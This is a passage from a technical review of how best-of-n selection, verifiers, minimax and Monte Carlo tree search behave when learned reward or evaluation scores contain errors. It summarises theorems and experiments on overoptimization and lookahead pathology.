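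Best-of-n can't do this, because it makes any given answer at most n times as likely. Best-of-2 has a divergence of up to 0.19, but it returns a score above 1,000 with probability at most 2 × 10⁻⁹. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a related limit in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. If the chance of a score above t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ), the gain in learned score grows at most as (log n)^(1/θ). When the tail is heavy, with θ = ½, going from 100 draws to 10,000 can raise this bound about fourfold. But the theorem limits only the learned score, and the true reward can fall while the learned score grows slowly.

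### Light and heavy tails

A very high score can come from a good answer or from a large error. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose that 10% of answers are right and have a true reward of 1, the rest are wrong and have a true reward of 0, and the learned score is the true reward plus an independent random error. An answer with score s then has an error of s − 1 if it is right and s if it is wrong. Observing the score therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is right by the error's probability density at s − 1 divided by its density at s.

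| Error distribution | Factor at s = 3 | Factor at s = 10 | Factor at s = 100 | Share right as s grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 12 | 13,000 | about 10⁴³ | 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 (exponential tails) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 23% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.04 | 10% |

When the verifier's errors are Gaussian, an answer with a higher score is always more likely to be right, but with Student's t errors the share of right answers peaks at 26%, at a score of about 2.3. At higher scores it falls back towards the original 10%, because an error of 100 is hardly rarer than an error of 99.

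Kwa and colleagues proved a general version for the average true reward of answers that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have much heavier tails, this average approaches the base model's average as the threshold rises. If the error tails fall faster than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved the corresponding results for best-of-n with bounded rewards, including the plateau for Laplace errors. In their simulations with Student's t errors and sample sizes up to 512, the true reward rose and then fell with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom (fewer mean heavier tails). With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fall back.

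Approaching these limits can require a very large n. In the table's example, reaching a score of 10 takes about a thousand draws with Student's t errors but around 10²⁰ with Gaussian ones. A light tail removes one cause of decline, but the remaining improvement may be too slow to justify the extra draws.

The assumption that errors are independent of the true reward matters just as much. Suppose the errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones. A score of 2 doubles the odds that an answer is right, but a score of 3 multiplies them by 0.83 and a score of 5 by 0.015. With enough draws, best-of-n returns almost only wrong answers, which is worse than choosing at random. Gui and colleagues proved that, with Gaussian errors of this kind, selection converges on the level of true reward where the errors vary most. In one of their simulations where best-of-n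 failed, the learned score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

This may explain why researchers have found overoptimization in reward models despite evidence that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. The distribution was close to Gaussian, which suggests light-tailed errors. They think the errors depend on the true reward.

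They also searched directly for token sequences that the same reward model scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, and its probability under the Llama model was about 10⁻⁵⁸². Best-of-n would never draw it, though a stronger optimiser might find it. (*Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses "heavy tail" differently, for bounded scores with many answers near the maximum, so its results aren't directly comparable.)

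### When more samples must eventually hurt

For best-of-n, the shape of the error distribution matters only through its effect on the ranking. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at rank u. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du,

with u running from 0 to 1. An extra draw changes the result only if it outscores the current winner. The probability that the winner's rank passes from below u to above it is u^n·(1 − u), since the first n draws must rank below u and the new one above it. This probability is highest near u = 1 − 1/n, so the hundredth draw mostly tests whether Q is rising or falling around the top 1% of scores.

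If Q never falls as the score rises, extra draws never lower the expected true reward V. But if Q falls steadily over some range ending at the highest score, V must eventually fall as n grows, however well the reward model ranks responses that score below that range.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this decline inevitable. They describe four possible curves: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise then a fall, and a fall then a rise. Which one occurs depends on whether the true reward rises or falls with rank at each end of the ranking. Their theorem states that V can turn at most once for any bounded true reward, and they use this in their method, HedgeTune, to look for the best n.

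That theorem is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.8 and for ranks above 0.99, and 0 elsewhere. Then V rises from 0.31 at n = 1 to 0.42 at n = 3, falls to 0.18 at n = 15, and rises again to 0.63 at n = 100. Gui and colleagues proved a weaker result, that V has no more turning points than Q. So V has at most one peak if Q has a single peak, but it can have several if Q has more turning points.

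They also showed how late a fault can appear. If two reward models have the same Q except in the top δ of ranks, their values of V differ by at most

(range of true rewards) × (1 − (1 − δ)^n).

A fault confined to the top 0.1% of samples by verifier score can change the expected reward by at most 3% of the range at n = 32, and up to 63% at n = 1,000. A developer who tests best-of-32 and sees steady improvement has therefore learned little about best-of-1,000.

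### Comparison with the A* bounds

For each problem, the A* bound limits the loss to the largest overestimate on an optimal path, however many states the search expands. The √(n·ε²) bound limits only the average loss over random draws, so a particular run can do much worse.

The best-of-n bound is easier to use in one respect, because it doesn't require knowing an optimal path. A developer can estimate ε by randomly sampling answers from the base model and having people or an exact checker determine their true rewards. But the estimate must include errors too rare to matter in ordinary use, because they matter when n is large.

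The bound grows with n because we know only the average error. If every error were limited, the earlier 2ε bound on the loss from choosing among the drawn answers would hold for any n. A* also needs a limit on individual errors, but only on overestimates along one optimal path.

Extra computation also affects the two guarantees in opposite ways. In weighted A*, lowering the weight w towards 1 tightens the guarantee but usually requires expanding more states. In best-of-n, drawing more answers improves the chance of including a good one but loosens the bound on the reward model's error, so beyond some n the whole guarantee gets worse.

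## What best-of-n experiments measured

In theory, best-of-n can lower the true reward as n grows, but we can't work out from the theorems how often this happens or at what n. To find out, experimenters need the true reward of the chosen answers at many values of n. Human judgements on that scale are expensive, so most experiments either replace people with a large reward model or use questions with known answers.

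### A large reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then drew answers from a GPT-3 model, picked the one that one of the smaller reward models scored highest, and recorded its gold score.

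Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. With the average gold score at n = 1 set to zero, the gold score of best-of-n followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Since the divergence grows only as log n, the fall is slow when counted in samples. If the peak is at n = 100, best-of-n does no worse than a single draw until n is about five million.

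Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 and found that it still predicted the gold scores well. It can't hold for every n, because the gold score it predicts eventually falls below that of any real answer.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so heavy selection reduced their gold scores less. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but training once on 8,000 different ones did. Above the 2,000 threshold, more data improved gold scores, but α and β showed no clear trend. The size of the base model had little effect on overoptimization. A base model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

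Gao and colleagues also trained the base model by reinforcement learning against the same reward models. The gold score followed d(α − β log d), and it took far more divergence to rise and fall than with best-of-n. The same divergence can therefore correspond to different amounts of overoptimization in different methods. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold score against learned score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Penalizing divergence during training didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence and worked much like stopping early, but Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

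The smooth curves are averages over many questions. On a single question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55, higher than the sponge, though most people wouldn't rank it higher. The gold model has errors of its own, which this kind of experiment can't measure.

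### How much search a dataset supports

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposed that the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the maximum divergence from the base model that selection may cause.

In their theory, each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and it suits a given prompt with probability p. They proved that no method of using the comparisons can gain more than

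σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The limit from K follows from a standard inequality. The reward is Gaussian under the base model, so any method within divergence K of that model can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Rewards are independent, so the comparisons give no information about any other answer. The gain is therefore at most the expected maximum of about 2pM Gaussian draws, roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)).

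They also constructed a dataset that comes close to this limit. It includes a comparison of every pair among √(2M) answers, which ranks them completely. When both K and p√(2M) are large, the gain is about σ√(2·min(K, log(p√(2M)))). The same rates hold if the labels are noisy.

For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the rule can be restated as a number of samples. If M is 300,000 and p is 0.01, the upper limit on the gain stops rising at about n = 16,000, while the gain from the constructed dataset stops rising at about n = 20. Ten times as many comparisons would multiply the first number by ten and the second by about three. The useful number of samples therefore grows with the dataset, at a rate between √M and M, but this range is too wide to use for choosing n, and nobody knows p for a real dataset.

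The rule also limits the gain from search but does not predict a decline. In the theory, the constructed score is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, so searching beyond what the data supports wastes effort but does not make the result worse. A trained network's score is not guaranteed to be the best estimate, so searching too far against it can make the result worse.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, making 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They trained ten reward models at each of three sizes (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each model, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

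For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The fit was nearly as good when noise changed a third of the labels. It also held when best-of-n was replaced with exponential weighting of the samples, which approximates an ideal form of reinforcement learning. According to the fit, increasing M from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise the peak about three quarters as much as increasing it from 600 to 6,000.

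The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. A linear function of log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest model, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than √log M. Over this range, log M and √log M are almost linearly related. With noiseless labels, √log M fitted the larger models better by a small but statistically significant margin.

The experiment also supports the formula more than the mechanism behind it. The test prompts and their answers were new, so none of the candidates had appeared in a comparison. Taken literally, the theory predicts no gain in that case. The reward models did well because networks generalize from one answer to another, which the theory represents only through p. Since M grew through the addition of prompts, we don't know what effect more comparisons on the same prompts would have had.

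### Accuracy on questions with known answers

Using questions with known answers avoids the gold model's errors. Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n on school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry (both from MMLU). They drew about 20,000 answers to each question from each base model and resampled these to simulate best-of-n. With OASST, the smallest of their four reward models, accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as n grew.

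The table shows the change in accuracy from one draw to the best of 8,192, as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| Task | Base model | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | Armo-RM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| GSM8K | Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +1.2 | +5.7 | +5.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +11.5 | +27.4 | +30.5 |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |
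| MATH | Phi-3-Mini | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |
| MATH | Phi-3-Small | −4.9 | +5.3 | +20.0 | +8.4 |
| MATH | Mistral-7B | −20.1 | +47.5 | +133.1 | +102.1 |

With OASST, selecting from 8,192 answers was usually worse than not selecting. With the other three reward models, selecting was better in every combination tested, including those on MMLU, although the MMLU results are noisy. A gain at 8,192 doesn't rule out a higher peak at a smaller n, but several of the curves with stronger reward models showed no decline.

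### Larger samples that kept helping

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) obtained steady gains without a separate reward model. They drew 200 answers to each question from Gemini 1.5 Pro and had the same model check each answer 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the answer as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and judged the answer right or wrong. They selected the answer most often judged right. If the top-scoring answers were nearly tied but disagreed, the model compared them in pairs.

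| Task | Questions | One answer | Most common of 200 | Highest-scoring of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 |

Each figure is the number of correct answers in a single run. With 50 checks per answer, accuracy on the AIME was still rising at 200 samples, while the accuracy of choosing the most common answer had levelled off. On one AIME question, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the same wrong answer and only one was right. The right solution scored 0.98, and none of the 124 scored above 0.36.

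When Zhao and colleagues looked only at questions for which the sample contained a correct answer, accuracy still rose with the number of samples. This is surprising because a larger sample should make verification harder by giving the checker more wrong answers to reject. They think accuracy rose because a larger sample is more likely to include a correct solution that is also well written, and such solutions are easier to verify.

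The method didn't help on the Olympiad questions in LiveBench, where it got 10 of 44 right, against 11 for choosing the most common answer. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the unusual format of those questions. The method also cost about $650 per question before they added a cheap preliminary screening.

Several verifiers from 2026 also do more work on each answer. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to check a solution forwards from the premises and backwards from the conclusion, running Python code where needed. The table gives the best-of-32 and best-of-128 accuracy (%) for their verifier and four of the many others they compared it with.

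| Verifier | GSM8K, n = 32 | GSM8K, n = 128 | MATH500, n = 32 | MATH500, n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 70.0 | 62.5 | 38.8 | 33.8 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 77.9 | 73.4 | 45.6 | 46.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 91.2 | 91.5 | 54.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 94.5 | 95.4 | 65.2 | 70.2 |
| Their verifier (4B) | 93.0 | 93.3 | 73.8 | 79.0 |

The weakest verifier lost accuracy on both tasks, and the paper's own verifier gained more than five points on MATH500. The model with 70 billion parameters barely improved on that benchmark, so size doesn't explain the difference.

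The same approach has worked outside mathematics. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a verifier that writes a predicted test report for each candidate bug fix. Using it to choose among eight candidates raised the share of bugs fixed from 55.0% to 68.2%, compared with about 59.5% for two earlier verifiers. *FineVerify* (2026) splits web research questions into smaller ones and checks the candidate answers against evidence for each. Accuracy rose from 49.5% with one sample to 67.5% with 12 and 70.0% with 16.

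### What separates the rising curves from the falling ones

When answers are either right or wrong, best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used this to work out when accuracy changes direction as n grows. Going from one draw to two helps if a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. At large n, accuracy depends only on the highest scores in each group. Accuracy can therefore rise and then fall if a reward model scores right answers above wrong ones more than half the time but gives its highest scores to wrong answers.

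Suppose both groups have Gaussian scores, with means μ_c for right answers and μ_w for wrong ones, and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

This is very sensitive to the spreads. Let right answers lead by 1 on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2, n* is about 270,000, but if it is 1.3, n* is about 260. A small improvement in a verifier can therefore move the decline out of sight. (The formula is only approximate, and it ignores how common right answers are.)

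Yano and colleagues used six recent reward models that rank highly on a standard benchmark to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and base model. Right answers had the higher average score in about 89% of cases, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. The conditions for accuracy to rise and then fall as n grows are therefore common even with good reward models, and accuracy did fall at large n in some of their tests.

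This also helps to explain why repeated checking works. On the AIME question with one right solution, checking each solution once would have passed up to about 45 of the 124 that shared a wrong answer. Averaging 50 checks reduces the random variation in scores about sevenfold, so a wrong answer is very unlikely to be selected by chance. Averaging doesn't help when the checker accepts a wrong answer every time, which is the same problem Iyengar found with panels of judges.

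Such mistakes are more common on harder questions. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had accepted. The accepted answers were wrong more often on questions that had needed more samples before any answer passed.

In experiments with the more careful verifiers, the largest number of samples per question ranged from 8 to 200, too few to reliably expose rare faults. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong but certain to get the top score, such an answer appears in 18% of sets of 200 and in nearly all sets of 8,192. Huang and colleagues measured gains at 8,192 samples, which shows that some reward models have few such faults on ordinary mathematics questions. Nobody has run the 50-check method with that many samples, and doing so at its original price would cost about $27,000 per question.

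## Whether looking further ahead reduces evaluation errors

Best-of-n applies a learned score to finished answers, but a chess program has to score unfinished games because it can't play every line to the end. Programmers have long relied on looking further ahead to compensate for errors in those scores, and in chess this works very well. In some games, however, deeper search chooses worse moves, and the guarantee that favours lookahead depends on assumptions that a practical search often breaks.

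### Minimax with estimated values

The classical method for two-player games is minimax. The program lists its moves, the opponent's replies, and so on down to a fixed depth. It estimates the value of each position at that depth (the leaves) and works backwards. Each earlier position takes the highest value among its successors if the program is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is.

Suppose moves A and B each allow two replies. The replies to A lead to positions worth 0.7 and 0.3, and the replies to B lead to positions worth 0.5 and 0.6. Then A is worth 0.3 and B is worth 0.5, so the program plays B. If the evaluation wrongly gives 0.8 to the position worth 0.3, the value of A rises to 0.7 and the program plays A, which lets the opponent reach the position that is really worth 0.3.

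Minimax search favours leaves with optimistic errors when it takes a maximum and leaves with pessimistic errors when it takes a minimum. Abramson (1985), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, objects that it computes the minimax of estimates rather than an estimate of the minimax value, and the two generally differ.

### A guarantee for full lookahead

The favourable theorem is easiest to state for a single agent that collects rewards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. Let V*(s) be the highest total discounted reward obtainable from state s, and suppose the agent's estimate of V*(s) is never off by more than ε.

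The agent has an exact model of its world. For every sequence of H actions, it adds up the discounted rewards and adds γ^H times the estimated value of the final state. It takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total, then plans again from the next state.

The rewards along the way are exact, so each total is off by at most γ^H·ε. The best total available after a given first action is then off by no more than that either. By the 2ε bound on choosing by a score, the chosen action gives up at most 2γ^H·ε compared with the best one, assuming perfect play afterwards. The agent's later play isn't perfect, but each later choice gives up at most the same amount, discounted. The total loss is therefore at most

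2γ^H·ε·(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γ^H·ε / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no state is worth more than 10. If ε is 0.5, which is 5% of that maximum, the bound is 9 for one step of lookahead, 3.5 for ten steps and 1.2 for twenty. With γ = 0.99, the maximum value is 100, so a 5% error makes ε equal to 5. The bound is then 990 for one step, and it is uninformative until it drops below 100, which takes 230 steps.

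The bound requires the error to be below ε at every state the search can reach, so a small average error isn't enough. The search must also cover every sequence of actions, and with ten actions per step there are ten billion sequences of length ten. Finally, the bound shrinks with depth only because of discounting. In chess, where a win counts the same whenever it comes, γ is 1 and the loss per move can be as large as 2ε at any depth short of the end of the game.

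Searching deeper doesn't raise this worst-case error, because taking a maximum or minimum never increases the largest error. But depth can change how often a large error reaches the top of the tree. If one leaf in twenty is badly wrong, ε is the size of that error, and the theorem doesn't limit how often it determines the move.

### Trees in which deeper search decides worse

Around 1980, Dana Nau and Don Beal independently discovered that searching deeper can make errors more frequent, an effect now called lookahead pathology. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) studies infinite trees in which every position is won or lost, and every position where the choice matters has m correct moves and n wrong ones. The evaluation makes independent errors with the same distribution at every leaf. Nau proved that for almost every such distribution, and for all but finitely many pairs m and n, the chance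 of choosing a correct move tends to m/(m + n) as the search deepens, which is the same as the chance when choosing at random.

*Properties of Forward Pruning in Game-Tree Search* (Lim and Lee, 2006) describes a model by Judea Pearl that makes the mechanism easy to calculate. The model is a game tree with two moves per position, and each position is labeled won or lost for the player about to move. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. The share of won positions is the same at every level only if it is 0.618.

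Let u be the chance that the evaluation mistakes a lost position for a won one, and v the chance of the opposite mistake. One level higher, the chances are

u′ = 1 − (1 − v)²,

v′ = 0.236·u² + 0.764·u·(1 − v).

In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. Misjudging either one makes the position look won, which gives the first formula. The second formula covers won positions, of which 76.4% have only one winning move. In these, the program misses the win if it misjudges the winning move and judges the other correctly. In the remaining 23.6%, both moves win, so the program misses the win only if it misjudges both.

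The formulas give these results when the rate of each kind of error is 5% at the leaves. The last column applies to a choice between one winning move and one losing move, with ties broken at random.

| Levels above the leaves | Lost position looks won | Won position looks lost | Wrong move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 10.2% | 10.8% | 10.5% |
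| 6 | 13.9% | 15.5% | 14.7% |
| 8 | 18.0% | 21.7% | 19.8% |
| 10 | 21.7% | 29.6% | 25.7% |

When errors are small, u′ is about 2v and v′ is about 0.76u, so the error rate grows by about half with every two levels. It grows even though minimax filters out most individual errors. Lim and Lee proved that, in a tree with b moves per position, changing a single value affects the position two levels up with probability at most 1/b. But that position has b² descendants two levels down, and any of them may be wrong.

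Searching deeper can still make decisions worse when the evaluation improves towards the end of the game, as it often does. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found this in a game that Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid of random ones and zeros. The players take turns cutting it in half and discarding one half, until the last remaining square decides the winner. The evaluation counts the ones. Comparing these counts directly finds the winning move 95% of the time with three moves left, against 60% with fourteen moves left, so a deeper search uses more accurate evaluations.

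Nau then changed only how the board is filled. In this second version, which he called an incremental game, each move adds or subtracts a point, and the sign of the final total decides the square's value. Positions that share most of their history therefore have similar prospects. The table gives the share of correct decisions with fourteen moves left.

| Search depth | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
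|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

At depth 13 both reach 100%, because the search then sees the end of the game.

### Why chess mostly escapes

A chess position that is good for White usually stays good for White after an ordinary move, so chess resembles the incremental game more than Pearl's. Luštrek (2004), in *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model*, built this similarity into random trees by giving each position a real number close to its parent's. He then added Gaussian noise at the leaves and found that deeper search reduced the error in nearly every setting. Pathology reappeared when he confined the values to a range too narrow for them to spread out around their parents' values. To check the model, he ran the chess program Crafty on 450,000 positions and found that the evaluations after each move clustered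 around the evaluation before it in roughly a bell curve.

When positions have real values instead of being simply won or lost, taking a maximum can reduce the noise in their estimates. If two moves are equally good and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors with the same standard deviation, the larger estimate has 0.83 times that standard deviation. It is also too high by 0.56 of the original standard deviation on average, but this has little effect on the choice between positions at the same level because they have much the same bias. If one move is far better than the other, the error in its estimate passes up the tree unchanged.

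Pearl offered a different explanation, that real games contain many positions where the outcome is certain, such as a checkmate in the middle of the tree, and that a deeper search finds more of them. Abramson tested this by changing the evaluation for Pearl's game to recognise some forced wins, such as a full row of ones, and playing 100 random games at each depth. The new evaluation was not pathological in any setting where the plain count of ones had been. Both explanations may be right, since exact values and similar siblings each slow the growth of errors.

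Nau, Luštrek and colleagues combined the proposed causes in one set of simulations in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010). In these simulations, pathology was strongest when positions had many moves, when neighbouring positions had unrelated values, and when the evaluation could return only a few different numbers. More moves create more chances for error, and a coarse evaluation produces ties that the program has to break at random. They also found pathological situations in two chess endgames, the board game kalah and the 8-puzzle. So although deep search works well in chess overall, it doesn't help in every position.

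In single-agent problems such as the 8-puzzle, evidence conflicts on whether admissible heuristics prevent pathology. The pathfinding paper *Thinking Too Much* cites work by Luštrek on small artificial trees, in which admissible and consistent heuristics prevented it, and an 8-puzzle experiment by Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko, in which pessimistic heuristics, which overestimate the remaining cost, prevented it. The A* theorems don't resolve this conflict because they apply to a search that runs until it selects a goal, whereas these programs make a move after a limited lookahead.

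### Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax to a fixed depth spends as much effort on hopeless moves as on promising ones, apart from those it can prove irrelevant. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) spends its simulations on moves with a high average value or few visits. It became prominent in programs for the board game Go, and developers now also apply it to reasoning steps in language models. Each simulation has four steps:

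1. Selection. Starting at the root, follow moves down the tree, at each position choosing the one that scores highest on a selection rule.
2. Expansion. On reaching a position that isn't yet in the tree, add it.
3. Evaluation. Estimate its value, by playing random moves to the end of the game or by asking a trained network. If the game is over, use the actual result.
4. Averaging back. Include this value in the running average of every position on the path, and add one to their visit counts.

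The most common version, called UCT, selects the move with the highest value of

average value + c·√(ln N / n),

where N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of visits to the position after the move, and c is a constant. Suppose N is 100 and c is 1. A move with 80 visits and an average of 0.6 scores 0.84, while a move with 20 visits and an average of 0.5 scores 0.98, so the next simulation tries the second move. In a two-player game, the program reverses the values at the opponent's turns. When the simulations run out, it plays the move with the highest average.

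An average is less sensitive than a maximum to one badly overrated leaf, since that leaf is only one visit among many. But the average also includes replies that a good opponent would never choose. If a move loses to just one reply out of thirty, its average looks good until the search has found that reply and visited it often enough to outweigh the others.

### More simulations, worse moves

Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT finds the best move given unlimited simulations. But Nguyen and Ramanujan found in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) that when the number is finite, adding simulations can make UCT's choice of move worse.

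They generated artificial games from the root downwards, marking each position as a win for one side or the other. If the player to move is losing, every move keeps the position lost. If the player to move is winning, one move, chosen at random, keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 0, every move from a winning position keeps the win, and at a rate of 1, only one move does.

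To make the evaluation realistic, they collected scores from the chess engine Stockfish for about 100,000 positions, separated the winning positions from the losing ones, and drew each artificial position's score at random from the matching group. For each setting, they generated 500 games of up to 50 moves and compared UCT's accuracy after 10 simulations with its accuracy after up to 100,000.

With a critical rate of 1, accuracy eventually fell below its starting level for every exploration constant c, every number of moves per position and both sets of Stockfish scores. With a rate of 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and c was large. With a rate of 0.5, the decline almost disappeared. Minimax search showed the same decline in these games, most clearly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

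The cause can operate even when every evaluation is exact. Suppose each position has two moves and the critical rate is 1. At first, the right move leads to a won position and the wrong move to a lost one, a difference of 1 in the share of won positions. One level down the difference is 1/2, then 1/4, and after ten levels it is about 0.001. Most positions in an evenly spread tree lie near the bottom, so a search that averages over all of them gives the two moves almost the same value. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that UCT makes worse decisions for this reason if c is at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)), where N is now the total number of simulations. For 1,000 simulations that is about 8,500, far above any sensible setting, but much smaller values had the same effect in their experiments.

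How far this applies to real games is less clear. They measured critical rates in chess, treating the results of deep Stockfish searches as the truth, and found rates above 0.9 in about 40–50% of positions, so by that measure their harshest games aren't unrealistic. But they drew each position's score independently, given who was winning. An engine's errors on neighbouring positions are correlated, which helps protect chess from the effect. They didn't demonstrate the effect in a real game, and they recommend that users plot performance against the number of simulations before relying on UCT.

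### How long the worst case can last

Even when UCT is guaranteed to find the best move eventually, it can take an extremely long time. Coquelin and Munos (2007) show this in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* with a chain of D decisions, where the player can stop or continue at each one. Stopping at the first decision gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, stopping at the second gives 1 − 2/D, and so on down to zero at the last. Continuing through all D decisions gives a reward of 1.

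Every step along the best path reveals a smaller reward than the last, so the averages favor stopping early. To reach the end, the search must continue D times in a row, and only the exploration term favors continuing. Each level therefore needs many more visits than the level below it. For UCT, whose exploration term grows only with the logarithm of N, the visits at one level are at least of order exp(n/(2D²)), where n is the number of visits one level down. Applying this bound repeatedly gives a tower of exponentials whose height grows in proportion to D. Regret, the total reward lost by not following the best path from the start, is just as large.

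Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, repaired an oversight in the original proofs and extended them to the rule in AlphaGo and its successors,

average value + c·P·√N / (n + 1),

where P is the probability that a policy network gives to the move. If the network gives both moves a probability of ½, the number of simulations grows as a double exponential in D. With D = 20 and c = 4, they put it at 2^2048 or more, though a plain search of every branch would need only about a million steps. (The closed formula they print gives 2^256 for this case, but repeated use of the inequality behind it does give more than 2^2048.)

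A policy network that favoured continuing would shorten the wait, and the bound in its original form would not apply to a program that never revisits a finished game. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) points out that such worst cases don't explain why UCT plays Go well with a few thousand simulations. But these cases do rule out a general guarantee for MCTS like the one full lookahead has, since the quality of a decision after a practical number of simulations depends on the shape of the tree.

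### Search with a learned model and value

Robot control looks like a better case for the lookahead theorem, because rewards are discounted and no opponent interferes. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a model that predicts the next state and reward, and can search through it before acting. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) found in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that errors in the value estimate matter more than errors in the model. Researchers have usually blamed disappointing results on model errors, which accumulate over a long prediction.

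Chang and colleagues compared two similar programs for controlling simulated bodies. TD-MPC2 searches before each action. It samples sequences of three actions, scores each by adding the predicted rewards to a learned value for the final state, samples again near the best sequences, and carries out the first action of the resulting sequence. MR.Q also learns a model but acts directly from a learned policy, without search. They added TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q, removed it from TD-MPC2, and measured the effect on 17 tasks.

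Search improved TD-MPC2 on 12 of the tasks and made MR.Q worse on 16. The accuracy of their predictions didn't explain the difference. For example, on a task where a humanoid figure has to stand up, MR.Q's predictions of total reward were off by about 4 points and TD-MPC2's by about 41. Yet search lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points on a scale of 1,000 and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

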